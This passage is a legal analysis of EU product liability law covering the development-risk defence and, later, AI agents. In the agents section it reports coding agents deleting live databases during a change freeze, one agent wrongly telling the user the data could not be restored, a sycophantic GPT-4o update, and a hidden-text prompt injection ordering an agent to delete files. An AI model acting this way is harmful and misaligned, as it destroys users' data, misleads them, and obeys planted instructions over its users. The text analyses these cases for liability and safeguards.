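### National laws that are not ready

The packer will sue under the national law that implements the Directive, but many countries do not have one yet. Member states must transpose the Directive by 9 December 2026. In September, Baird (2026) counted three that had done so and twelve with draft legislation. The law firm Covington (2025), in an overview last updated in August 2026, names the three as Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and five other countries had published bills by then.

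Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that member states may not add stricter or weaker rules, but Covington found meaningful differences emerging where the Directive leaves them a choice. According to the *PLD Implementation Tracker*, the German government wants to copy the Directive as closely as possible, but the Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions are particularly challenging for German law.

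If the packer's country misses the deadline for transposing the Directive, she cannot rely on the Directive directly against the robot's maker, because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. The court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows. It might be able to do this for the meaning of "defective", but it would struggle to read the Directive's five presumptions into a statute that contains none. She could then lose against the maker and have to seek compensation from the state for the late transposition.

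## Infected blood and undiscoverable defects: the development-risk defence

The company that sold the learning robot could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the defect, because anyone can calculate how far a robot travels before it stops. The maker of the camera above the palletising cell has a better argument. Suppose its tests showed that the frozen network misses about one in 10,000 people who reach into the opening, but not which people it will miss. A worker then reaches in wearing a silver rain cape, which nobody had ever tested the network on. The network fails to recognise her, and the arm breaks her wrist.

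Assume she proves that the camera was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Under the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, the maker still escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not make it possible to discover the defect. The maker knew before the first sale that the network tended to miss some people, but nobody knew that it failed to recognise people in silver rain capes, so a court must decide which of these is the defect. Courts applying a very similar defence in the 1985 directive have had to make the same choice about bags of blood and bottles of mineral water.

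### Origins in the thalidomide disaster

Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* traces the defence to thalidomide, a drug sold by a German company from 1957 and prescribed for nausea in pregnancy. About 4,000 babies in Germany were born with malformations. In 1976 Germany responded with a law making drug companies liable for development risks.

The EU's lawmakers could not agree on whether to do the same for all products. The European Commission's 1976 draft would have made producers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed exempting producers from liability for these defects. The 1985 directive was a compromise that included the defence but let each member state exclude it.

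### Whose knowledge counts

The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) is the leading ruling on what "knowledge" means. The British statute made the defence depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission objected that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence. The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply the statute in a way that conflicted with the directive, but the Court used the case to explain the defence.

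The test is the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced, in any industrial sector, regardless of what the producer itself knew or what precautions are usual in its industry. The knowledge must also have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of work that a researcher in Manchuria published only in Chinese in a local journal. But he considered one isolated opinion enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if every other scientist disagreed with it.

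Under this standard, the camera's maker cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors run the same tests. A single published paper reporting that cars' pedestrian detectors have trouble with reflective clothing counts against a maker of factory cameras too. Izquierdo Grau adds that machine translation has made it harder to plead ignorance of foreign research, so the Manchurian exception is narrowing.

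An English judge later suggested that the modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal is unpublished research kept inside one company's laboratory, so a rival's internal test results would not count against the camera's maker. Taken literally, this would also exclude the maker's own secret results, but a court would be very unlikely to accept that a defect was undiscoverable if the maker had already found it.

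### Hepatitis C in English blood

*A and Others v National Blood Authority and Others*, decided by the High Court of Justice in 2001, concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products since March 1988. About one bag of blood in 100 carried the virus. At first, only indirect ("surrogate") tests were available, and England did not use them. It began routine screening for the virus itself in September 1991. Doctors knew about the risk but told patients only if they asked, which patients very rarely did.

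Mr Justice Burton first held that the infected bags were defective, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. It did not matter whether the authority could have avoided the infections.

The authority then relied on the development-risk defence. It accepted that everyone in the field knew some blood was infected, but argued that no accessible knowledge would have enabled it to find the infection in a particular bag. The patients replied that the defence is unavailable once the risk is known. Burton found that the wording could support either side, so he based his decision on the directive's purpose, which was to make compensation easier to obtain. He reasoned that an exception for unknown risks should not protect a producer from liability for known ones. Once accessible information shows that some bags carry a virus, a producer that keeps supplying blood does so "at his own risk"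 and can insure itself. This applied even though the authority had a duty to supply hospitals and could not withdraw from the market.

Burton still allowed a producer to use the defence when a problem affects a few units, but only for injuries that occur before the problem becomes known.

No higher court reviewed the ruling. According to Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001), the government decided not to appeal because it wanted to spare the patients further uncertainty, although an appeal might have clarified the future liability of health service bodies.

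### HIV in Dutch blood

Two years earlier, an Amsterdam court had reached the opposite result in *Scholten v Sanquin*. *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*, a case note from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), describes how a patient received HIV-infected blood during heart surgery. The donor had presumably caught the virus too recently for tests to detect it. The foundation that supplied the blood put the risk of such an infection at one in a million.

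The Dutch court agreed with the patient that the blood was defective. The remaining risk was not general knowledge, so the public could expect blood to be free of HIV. But the court accepted the development-risk defence because, in its view, the defence covers risks a producer knows about but cannot avoid. A newer test that might have found the virus was not yet practical for screening donated blood.

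BIICL considers the decision wrong, and Burton doubted whether anyone had argued the point about known risks before the Dutch court. Still, the directive's wording gives the decision some support. The same list of defences protects a producer if the defect probably did not exist when it supplied the product, and there "the defect" can only mean the one in the individual product. The term can naturally be read the same way in the development-risk defence, a few lines later. An Australian court read its own statute that way in 2000, when it dismissed a claim over oysters that carried hepatitis A. It was well known that oysters could carry the virus, but the seller had no way of discovering it in those particular oysters. However, the Australian statute refers more clearly to the individual goods than the directive does, so the ruling is a weak guide to EU law.

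The Dutch approach excuses too much. A producer could supply a product for decades, knowing it will injure a certain number of people each year, and never compensate any of them as long as no practical test can find the defective units. That is close to the fault-based liability that the directive was meant to supplement.

### An exploding bottle and a misfiring airbag

German courts first consider what kind of defect a product has. In *VI ZR 158/94* (1995), decided by the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, a nine-year-old girl was about to pick up a bottle of mineral water when it exploded and injured her left eye. The bottler refilled about 15,000 returnable bottles an hour. Workers inspected them by eye several times, a machine checked the base and mouth of each one, and a pressure chamber was supposed to burst the weak ones. According to the experts, even the best controls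 could not find every hairline crack.

The court nevertheless rejected the defence, for two reasons. First, it held that the defence covers only dangers in a product's design and construction, whereas a hairline crack is an undetected manufacturing fault in a single bottle. Second, people had long known that refilled bottles of fizzy water can explode. The girl won compensation for her financial losses. The court sent her claim for pain and suffering back to a lower court because that claim depended on fault.

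Burton agreed with the second reason but did not accept the first as a general rule. A manufacturing fault can also be unknown when it first appears, and he thought separate categories of defect did not belong in the directive.

A later German case is more like that of the camera. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), the side airbags of a BMW had fired without a crash. The driver said that he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the verge, and that the airbags had injured his carotid artery and caused a stroke. The lower court found that blows to the underside of the car had produced vibrations very similar to those of a crash. The airbag system had in effect misclassified the blows as a crash, as a neural network might.

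The Bundesgerichtshof accepted that this was not a manufacturing fault, since the system had behaved as designed. But it sent the case back, partly because it found legal errors in the lower court's reasoning on the development-risk defence. The manufacturer had recalled earlier models in Mexico and the United States in 1999 because their side airbags misfired, and had then changed the software. The lower court had reasoned that the manufacturer could trust the new software to have removed the risk, and that the manufacturer did not know of the danger in this model.

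According to *Kommentar zum BGH-Urteil vom 05.02.2013* (Burckhardt, 2013), a 2013 ruling clarified that the German defence applies only if nobody could have recognised the general risk of error that comes with the chosen design. It does not matter whether anyone could have recognised the specific fault that caused the injury.

### A maker that knows its network fails but not when

| Ruling | What must have been undiscoverable | Result for the camera |
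|---|---|---|
| England, hepatitis C (2001) | The risk in products of that kind | No defence, because the maker knew that the network misses some people |
| Amsterdam, HIV (1999) | The defect in the particular product, using practical tests | Possible defence, if no practical test would have revealed the problem with rain capes |
| Germany, bottle (1995) and airbag (2009) | A danger in the design | The defence is available in principle but probably fails, because the general risk of error is known |

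The argument against the defence is that an error rate of one in 10,000 is a known risk, like one infected bag in 100. The maker knew that the network would miss somebody, sold the camera anyway and could have bought insurance. Its own test report proves that it knew. The technical file required by the Machinery Regulation may be further evidence, because for some machines it must describe the system's limitations. A maker that ran no tests would be no better off, since the defence depends on what was known anywhere and the errors of trained networks are well documented.

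The maker's best reply is that "the network sometimes misses people" is too vague to count as knowledge of a defect. Engineers know that every complex product will sometimes fail. If that knowledge were enough, the defence would never apply, yet lawmakers kept it in 2024 and expressly counted software as a product. The patients in Burton's case could at least name the danger, hepatitis. The camera's maker could not have named silver rain capes as a danger, so it could not add them to the training data or warn factories about them.

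This reply has some force, but it is not enough to establish the defence. A court could require more than general knowledge that products fail and still reject the defence here, by asking whether accessible knowledge would have led a well-informed engineer to expect this *type* of failure. Unusual clothing is an obvious difficulty for a network that recognises people, so the defence would fail. Suppose instead that a new type of factory lamp flickers in a way that makes the network report an empty scene, and nobody had observed anything similar. A strict court might treat this as another lighting problem, but a more generous one could allow the defence for the first accidents, much as Burton would have done for the first patients with an unknown disease.

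The maker could also lose under the Amsterdam approach. No practical test could have found the virus in recently infected blood, but anyone could have found the camera's defect by putting on a silver rain cape, walking up to the cell and seeing the arm keep moving. The maker would have to argue, rightly, that there are too many possible scenes to test them all. But testing a few dozen common types of workwear would take only days, and a court might well expect any sensible selection to include rain capes. The defence would be stronger if the network had failed only in a rare combination of conditions, such as a rain cape, a low winter sun and a half-empty pallet behind the worker.

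Better tools for finding failures will weaken the defence further, because it is unavailable if the defect could have been discovered, even if nobody had found it.

Publishing the error rate would not help the maker much either. Burton accepted that a known risk can lower the safety that people are entitled to expect, but only if the public knows of the risk and accepts it, so the doctors' knowledge did not count against their patients. A court would probably treat the worker the same way if only the factory's safety engineer had read the camera's data sheet.

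### Design defect or manufacturing fault

In Germany the defence does not cover manufacturing faults, so the maker can use it only if the learned error counts as a design defect. There are arguments for classifying the error either way.

The camera overlooks people in rain capes, although its maker intended it to detect everyone. Training is a kind of production process, and it sometimes yields a bad result despite every precaution. In that respect the error resembles the hairline crack. It resembles a manufacturing fault even more if a batch of mislabelled training pictures caused it, since some legal scholars count defective raw materials among the causes of manufacturing faults.

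An error in a frozen network is better classed as a design defect. A manufacturing fault makes one unit differ from the others, whereas every copy of this network has the same error. Burton's test for "non-standard" products gives the same result, because it compares the product that caused the injury with others in its series. The airbag ruling also supports this view, since the system did what its design made it do, although nobody had wanted that result. A camera would have a manufacturing fault in the strict sense if its copy of the parameters was damaged during installation.

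The rarity of the camera's error can mislead, because every camera has the same defect and fails only in a few scenes. In the blood and bottle cases, only one unit in many was defective, but that unit would have been dangerous to almost anyone.

A robot that keeps learning is harder to classify. If one warehouse robot out of 500 has learned to cut a corner, it looks like a non-standard product because it differs from the other 499. But its design allowed it to learn the habit, and the others would probably have learned it from the same experience, so a court is likely to treat the habit as a design defect too. The manufacturer would gain little from this, because it has to assess hazards from the robot's intended evolution before sale, and a hazard it could foresee was discoverable.

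Calling the error a design defect does put the injured worker at a disadvantage. In the airbag case, the Bundesgerichtshof asked whether a safer design had been technically possible and economically reasonable. The manufacturer need not adopt an idea that exists only on the drawing board, but the greater the danger, the more it has to spend. The expert had mentioned ultrasonic sensors around the car that could confirm a collision before the airbags fired. For the camera, the obvious equivalent is a back-up laser scanner. In Germany, the maker may therefore do better to argue that there was no defect because no reasonable alternative existed than to rely on the development-risk defence. In England, Burton rejected that kind of argument, holding that what the producer could have done differently was irrelevant to whether the product was defective.

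### What the new Directive changes

Under the 1985 Directive, only knowledge from before the producer put the product into circulation counts. Article 11(1)(e) of the new Directive adds knowledge from the period when the product is within the manufacturer's control, including any time when the manufacturer can still supply updates.

Suppose the maker sells the camera in March 2027 and can update it over the internet. In June 2029 a research group publishes the first evidence that networks of this type fail to detect people in reflective clothing, and the worker's accident happens that September. Under the old rule, the maker could have argued that nobody knew of the problem in March 2027, but the 2029 publication defeats that defence under the new rule.

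If the maker could choose between knowledge at the time of sale and knowledge during the period of control, adding the period of control would be pointless, because knowledge grows and every maker would choose the earlier date. A maker might object that the article joins the two with "or", which could allow that choice. But the Commission's 2022 proposal, which Izquierdo Grau quotes, explained that the defect must have been undiscoverable "while the product was within their control".

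The case is harder if the research appears a month after the accident. The camera is still within the maker's control, so on a literal reading the later knowledge defeats the defence. A court would probably count only knowledge that existed at the time of the accident, since nobody could have used later research to prevent it, but the article does not expressly set that limit.

The final Directive is also more generous than the proposal in one respect, because it offers the defence to every company that can be liable, including importers, and not only to manufacturers.

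A maker of AI software can use the development-risk defence under the Directive. According to the legal blog Product Law Perspective, a company cannot use it if the defect results from software within the manufacturer's control, but this misreads Article 11(2). That exclusion applies "by way of derogation from paragraph 1, point (c)", which is the separate defence that the defect probably arose after sale. The development-risk defence is in point (e), which Article 11(2) does not mention.

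Recital 32 offers a better argument for excluding learned behaviour from the defence, because it provides that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A court could rely on the recital to interpret the defence narrowly for products that keep learning, but the recital cannot remove a defence that the article grants.

### Countries that exclude the defence

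Article 18 of the Directive lets member states exclude the defence. A state that already excludes it may continue to do so, even for all products, but must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of product and show that it is proportionate and in the public interest. The state must then wait up to six months while the Commission decides whether to issue an opinion.

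When Burton gave his judgment in 2001, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence. Faegre Drinker reports that Finland has confirmed it will continue to do so. *EU Product Liability Directive*, an overview by the law firm Reed Smith, counted Finland among twelve countries with draft legislation, so the exclusion was not yet law at that point. Baird found no known public progress by September on transposing the Directive in Luxembourg. Germany's bill keeps the defence except for products of genetic engineering. Baird lists the defence among the main points on which national laws may diverge.

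The worker in the rain cape would therefore not face the defence if Finnish law governed her claim. Under German law the maker would have to prove that nobody could have recognised the general risk of error, which would be very hard because the errors of trained networks are well documented.

A state could probably also exclude the defence for some AI products. "Trained systems that ensure a safety function in machinery" is a fairly specific category, and protecting workers is clearly in the public interest. Excluding the defence for "AI" in general would be harder to defend, because it would treat a chess program the same as a robot.

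### Whether to keep the defence

Supporters of the defence have made much the same argument since the 1970s. In 1979 the EU's Economic and Social Committee warned that liability for development risks could inhibit innovation, because insurance against unforeseeable risks was likely to be expensive. According to Izquierdo Grau, most stakeholders the Commission consulted before its 2022 proposal opposed removing the defence. Their opposition is weak evidence that the defence benefits society, since manufacturers have an obvious reason to want it.

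The insurance argument is sound for risks that nobody has thought of, because an insurer has nothing to base a premium on, but it is much less convincing for a risk with a known rate. *Hepatitis and Development Risks* (Salvador Coderch, Seuba and colleagues, 2000) reports that in 1999 Spain's Supreme Court ordered a laboratory to pay 300,506 euros to a patient who had caught hepatitis C from its blood. If every infection cost that much, a risk of one in 100 would add about 3,000 euros to the cost of each bag, a heavy burden for any blood service. A risk of one in a million, as in Amsterdam, would add 30 cents.

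The same calculation works for the camera. At ten entries an hour, it misses someone about once in 1,000 hours. If one miss in 1,000 leads to an injury that costs 300,506 euros, the maker has to set aside about 30 cents per operating hour, or about 2,600 euros a year for a cell that runs continuously. An insurer could easily price that, but it would want to know how much the miss rate varies between factories.

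The case for abolishing the defence starts with the Commission's 1979 observation that consumers bear the risk of the unknown if producers are not liable for development risks. An injured worker can spread that loss far less easily than a company that sells thousands of cameras. Izquierdo Grau argues that AI makes the problem worse because AI products typically behave unpredictably. If makers could rely on that unpredictability, injured people would often receive nothing, so he wants lawmakers to remove the defence for these products or courts to interpret it very narrowly.

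A narrow interpretation of the defence would achieve most of what he wants. If courts follow the English and German rulings, the defence will not cover the ordinary errors of trained networks, and makers will be able to use it only for types of failure that were new to science. Abolishing the defence would still help claimants in those few cases and spare them a dispute between experts about the state of research, but it would also leave makers with the risks that insurers find hardest to price. The stronger reason to legislate is that the EU Court of Justice has not yet decided between the English and Dutch approaches, so a national court could still follow the Amsterdam court.

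The published rulings give only a rough idea of how often the defence succeeds. It failed in the English blood case and the German bottle case and succeeded in Amsterdam, but three disputes are not a representative sample, and companies may settle claims they expect to lose. Better figures should come from the public database of judgments under the new Directive. The Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on how the Directive is working, including its costs and benefits and whether companies can obtain product liability insurance.

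## An AI agent deletes files or misadvises a user: what existing law covers

A software agent plans and carries out actions through other programs with little human involvement. Trained cameras and learning robots can injure people when they fail, but a software agent is more likely to destroy data, lose money or give bad advice. EU law imposes few checks on most such agents before sale, and the Product Liability Directive does not cover many of the losses they cause.

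Three incidents make good test cases. All of them happened before the new Directive applied, so this section treats each as if it had happened in the EU with a product first sold in 2027. This analysis does not determine whether any company was legally responsible for the real events.

### Three incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a Replit agent that writes and runs programs on request. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to the live database while it was still developing the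 program.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release. It acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company thought a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its evaluations and a trial with users looked good.

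The third incident, in April 2026, involved PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* relays the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This erased the live database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume, in nine seconds.

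Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the agent had found a token on the user's machine that gave access to everything the user had on Railway. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. The two accounts describe different stages of the recovery. Crane was rebuilding customers' bookings from a three-month-old backup, payment records and emails, and Railway later announced that it had recovered all the data. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), mentions a 30-hour outage.

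### What the AI Act requires of an agent

The Machinery Regulation applies to none of the three, because it covers software that is part of a machine or that protects people from one, and these agents were not connected to a machine.

The AI Act applies to AI agents but has no separate category for them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates both the model and the system, which can have different providers. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic would be the provider of the model and Cursor's maker the provider of the system.

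The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", because its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations or because the Commission has designated it, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards designation, and that the risk assessment has to consider use in agents. None of these duties expressly requires a model to get confirmation before it deletes a database. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. A provider can follow the official code of practice instead, but this gives it no presumption of conformity.

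The system must comply with the Act's bans and transparency rules. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that an agent that talks to people must tell them at the start of the first interaction that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure would not have helped anyone in the three incidents, because all the users already knew they were using an AI.

The ban on harmful manipulation is more relevant to GPT-4o. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Constant flattery might well distort a decision. But if the flattery was an accidental result of training, the provider would have a fairly strong argument that it had not manipulated anyone "purposefully".

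Any further duties depend on whether the system is high-risk, which for a software-only agent depends on its purpose. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by what they do. A recruitment agent that ranks applicants is high-risk. A coding agent is subject only to transparency duties under the Act, though the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may also apply if its code ends up in digital products. A coding agent that can delete a company's database can therefore be subject to far fewer duties than a recruitment agent that can't delete anything.

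The Commission may still change its approach. It describes its views on agents as "only preliminary". Its AI Office was still assessing the new risks in April, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*.

### When a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, an agent that can perform high-risk tasks, such as marking exams or assessing borrowers, is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission will then treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. It will consider how the provider presents the agent in its instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documentation.

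Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its presentation promotes high-risk uses, even if its terms of service forbid them. For example, an office assistant whose terms prohibit recruitment decisions is high-risk if a video on its website shows it ranking applicants. Arthur Cox, a law firm, notes that the draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so a provider could not avoid the classification by having one agent read the CVs, another score them and a third send the rejections.

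The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in the provider's materials. A provider whose materials don't mention exam marking could argue with some force that it doesn't intend that use, but if it advertises its assistant "for any task", it has specified a broad range of uses.

If the Commission's view prevails, most providers will probably exclude high-risk uses clearly in all their materials, which is much cheaper than meeting the high-risk requirements. The duties would then often fall on customers. For example, if a provider has properly excluded ranking job applicants and an employer uses its general assistant for that anyway, the employer changes the system's intended purpose and can legally become its provider.

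None of the three products is obviously high-risk. Writing software is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list does include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, the draft guidelines describe these as AI that directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. A coding agent does not do that. Emotional support is not on the list either, and in a May 2026 report summarised by Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission named therapy chatbots only as an issue to monitor. A chatbot could still be high-risk as a medical device if its provider intends it to treat an illness.

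### Which losses the Product Liability Directive covers

Article 6 of the European Union's Directive contains a closed list of the kinds of damage that can lead to a claim.

| Loss | Covered? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes | A user gives up a medicine on an assistant's advice and collapses |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | An assistant encourages a delusion, and the user needs psychiatric treatment |
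| Distress without a medical condition | Not by itself | A user is upset for days after an agent sends a private draft to a friend |
| Property that the owner uses at least partly in private life | Yes | An agent overwrites a laptop's control software and ruins the laptop |
| Property used only for work | No | An agent does the same to an office server |
| Private data | Yes | An agent deletes family photos |
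| Data used for work, even partly | No | An agent deletes a freelancer's list of clients |
| Pure economic loss | No | An agent books a flight for the wrong month |
| Harm to reputation, breach of privacy, discrimination | Not by itself | An assistant falsely states that a named person committed fraud |
| Any loss that a company suffers | No | An agent deletes a company's database |

The Directive covers damage to property used for both work and private purposes, but not the loss of data used for both. If a freelancer keeps family photos and client invoices on one laptop, she can claim for the laptop and the photos but not for the invoices. According to the recitals, lawmakers excluded professional data to avoid litigation "in an excessive number of cases". The exclusion is reasonable for companies, which can keep backups, buy insurance and negotiate contracts, but it is harder to defend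 for a freelancer, who has little more bargaining power than a consumer.

Her claim for the laptop also depends on who installed the agent. If she installed it herself, the laptop counts as property separate from the defective product that damaged it. If the laptop's manufacturer built the agent in, the Directive does not cover the laptop, because the Directive excludes damage to a product caused by its own defective component.

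The owner of deleted data can claim compensation only if the deletion caused her a loss. If she can restore deleted photos from a backup at no cost, for example, she has no material loss. If she has to pay a specialist to recover them, she can claim the fee. If they cannot be recovered, whether she can claim for their sentimental value depends on national law.

Pure economic loss is a loss of money that does not result from injury or from damage to property or data. Losses that do result from such harm are recoverable, but the two kinds can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a private investor keeps the only key to his bitcoins in a file. If an agent deletes the file, it has destroyed private data, and the loss of the coins' value arguably results from that. If the agent instead sends the coins to the wrong address, he loses the same amount but probably has no claim.

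In the Replit case, the Directive would have provided no compensation, because the data were professional and Lemkin got them back. The PocketOS case had more victims, but the Directive would not have compensated them either. PocketOS and the rental businesses are not natural persons. A traveller who lost a booking and had to pay more at the counter is a natural person, but the booking was the rental business's data and the higher price is pure economic loss. Only the GPT-4o update could have led to a claim, if it had damaged a user's health.

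### Who counts as the manufacturer

Suppose an agent like the one in the PocketOS case deletes a consumer's family photos from an online storage service. One company trained the model, another built the agent and a third runs the storage.

The Directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, so the company that built the agent is the manufacturer of the product. The model is a component, because that term includes intangible items connected to a product. The model's provider can therefore be liable too, like the supplier of the robot's planner, if the agent's builder integrated the model or agreed to its integration.

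*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system built on another company's model as a stack of layers in which different participants hold rights. Like the injured packer, the consumer can claim full compensation from the agent's builder, so she need not find out which layer failed.

The cause of the deletion matters more if the user sues the model's provider, which can use the component maker's defence and blame the agent's design or the builder's instructions. This defence has a good chance of succeeding if the builder let the model run any command without confirmation and the model misinterpreted a request to "tidy up". It is much weaker if the builder correctly passed on an instruction to delete nothing and the model deleted files anyway.

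The agent's own explanation is poor evidence of which company's component failed. In both database incidents, when the user asked what had happened, the agent wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken. The agent generated this text after the event, and it does not record what led to the deletion. Replit's agent also gave Lemkin wrong information about restoring the data. A log of the instructions the agent received and the commands it ran would be far more useful.

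The position of the third company depends on how its tool came to be connected.

| How the agent came to use the tool | Is the agent's builder liable for defects in the tool? | Is the tool's supplier liable? |
|---|---|---|
| The builder integrated it or presents it as part of the agent | Yes | Yes, if the defective tool made the agent defective |
| The user connected it, and the builder at most recommended it | No | Yes, if the tool is itself a defective product |
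| The agent found an access token and used the tool unprompted | No, but the agent may be defective for doing this | Yes, if the tool is itself a defective product |

The PocketOS deletion belongs in the last row. Railway might argue that hosting data is a service, and the Directive does not cover services as such. But the Directive expressly covers software that customers use over the internet, and the interface that carried out the deletion is software. Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent. If a consumer sued, a court could find both products defective and hold both companies liable for the full loss.

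### What safety people may expect of a product with no fixed task

A product is defective if it lacks safety, so an agent that wipes the user's disk may be defective. Poor performance, such as writing slow code, is not enough to make it defective.

A court can start from the warehouse robot's job, but an agent that accepts any request has no single job, so the court would have to ask what precautions people may expect in every task. These might include leaving data outside the task alone, obeying an instruction to change nothing, and asking before doing something irreversible. Like the fixed limits around the robot's learned planner, these precautions apply whatever the agent is trying to achieve.

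How the builder presents the agent also matters. If advertising encourages people to let it work unattended overnight, they may expect it to do so safely. An unsafe agent is still unsafe if it carries a notice that "AI can make mistakes".

After the deletion, Replit's chief executive wrote that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", Fortune reported. This statement would be useful evidence of what customers may expect. The company then separated test data from live data, and Replit's *Development and production* explains that changes during development no longer directly modify a published app's data. As with the robot's planner, this later improvement does not by itself prove a defect. Railway's 48-hour delay is somewhat better evidence of one, because the company already offered the delay in its dashboard when the agent used the interface that lacked it.

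Unlike the injured packer, the user of a coding agent can seldom rely on a breach of safety law, because few mandatory safety requirements address what the agent may delete. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also predicts disputes over what "defect" means for complex, adaptive systems. Courts may therefore rely on good engineering practice. Nannini and colleagues recommend using software outside the model to limit an agent's access rights, so that the limits hold even if the model makes a bad decision. If most builders do this, a court could reasonably expect it of the rest.

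### Whether bad advice can be a defect

Suppose that after an update like GPT-4o's, an assistant praises a user with bipolar disorder for stopping his medication, and he ends up in hospital. The Directive covers his injury, but the provider could argue that the assistant only gave him information, which is not a product.

Case law gives this argument some support. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court held that inaccurate advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product.

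An assistant differs from the newspaper because its software generates the advice. Under the Directive, software can cause damage "through its execution", and live traffic data counts as a component of a navigation system. The GPT-4o problem was also a general tendency that an update had introduced, whereas the newspaper printed one wrong word. A claim is therefore fairly strong if the harmful advice results from a general property of the software, such as excessive agreement, and weaker if the assistant accurately repeats a false statement from a website.

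The company's withdrawal of the update would help the user, because courts must take a company's own safety interventions into account, although these do not create a presumption of a defect. The testers' unease would make it hard for the company to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem. Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because people with bipolar disorder sometimes stop taking their medication without encouragement. The user would need the conversation to show that he was still undecided when he asked.

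### User instructions, stored memory and attacks

A user's own fault can reduce the compensation or rule it out. If she tells an agent to delete a folder and has forgotten what is in it, the agent may not be defective. An unclear order such as "free up some space" is different, because the builder can foresee that people will give it. If she switched off the agent's requests for confirmation, a court might hold her partly responsible, though it should also consider why the builder offered that setting and how the builder described it. Lemkin, by contrast, had told the agent to change nothing.

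The agent's builder might also blame the user for having no backup. The Directive's example of fault is a user who negligently fails to install an update, and failing to keep a backup is comparable. But many people keep no backup of their photos, so it would be harsh to call this negligent if the builder sells the agent to beginners. The builder cannot settle the question in its terms of use, because the Directive does not let a contract limit liability to an injured person.

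Many agents store notes about their users, so their behaviour can change even when the model is frozen. Suppose a user tells an agent that it may delete old receipts without asking. The agent saves this as "the user does not want to confirm deletions" and months later deletes her photos without asking. The builder's software turned a harmless instruction into a dangerous one. When a court considers the product's ability to keep learning, it should count stored memory as learning. The builder would have a better case if the user had written the note herself.

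The user should save a copy of the agent's memory before correcting it, since the copy may be the only proof of what went wrong. Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour has drifted. A dated record of every change to the memory would at least make drift caused by those changes traceable.

Third parties can attack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email with a command in white text on a white background to delete all the user's files. Under Article 13, the attacker's involvement does not reduce the builder's liability if the agent was defective, for example because it was less secure than people are entitled to expect. Requiring the user to confirm mass deletions would have stopped this attack, even if, as the builder might argue, no model resists every hidden instruction.

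Whether the Directive applies also depends on the kind of loss. If the hidden text makes the agent send the user's medical letters to a stranger, the Directive does not cover the leak, because nothing has been destroyed. The user would have to seek compensation under data protection law.

### The open-source exclusion

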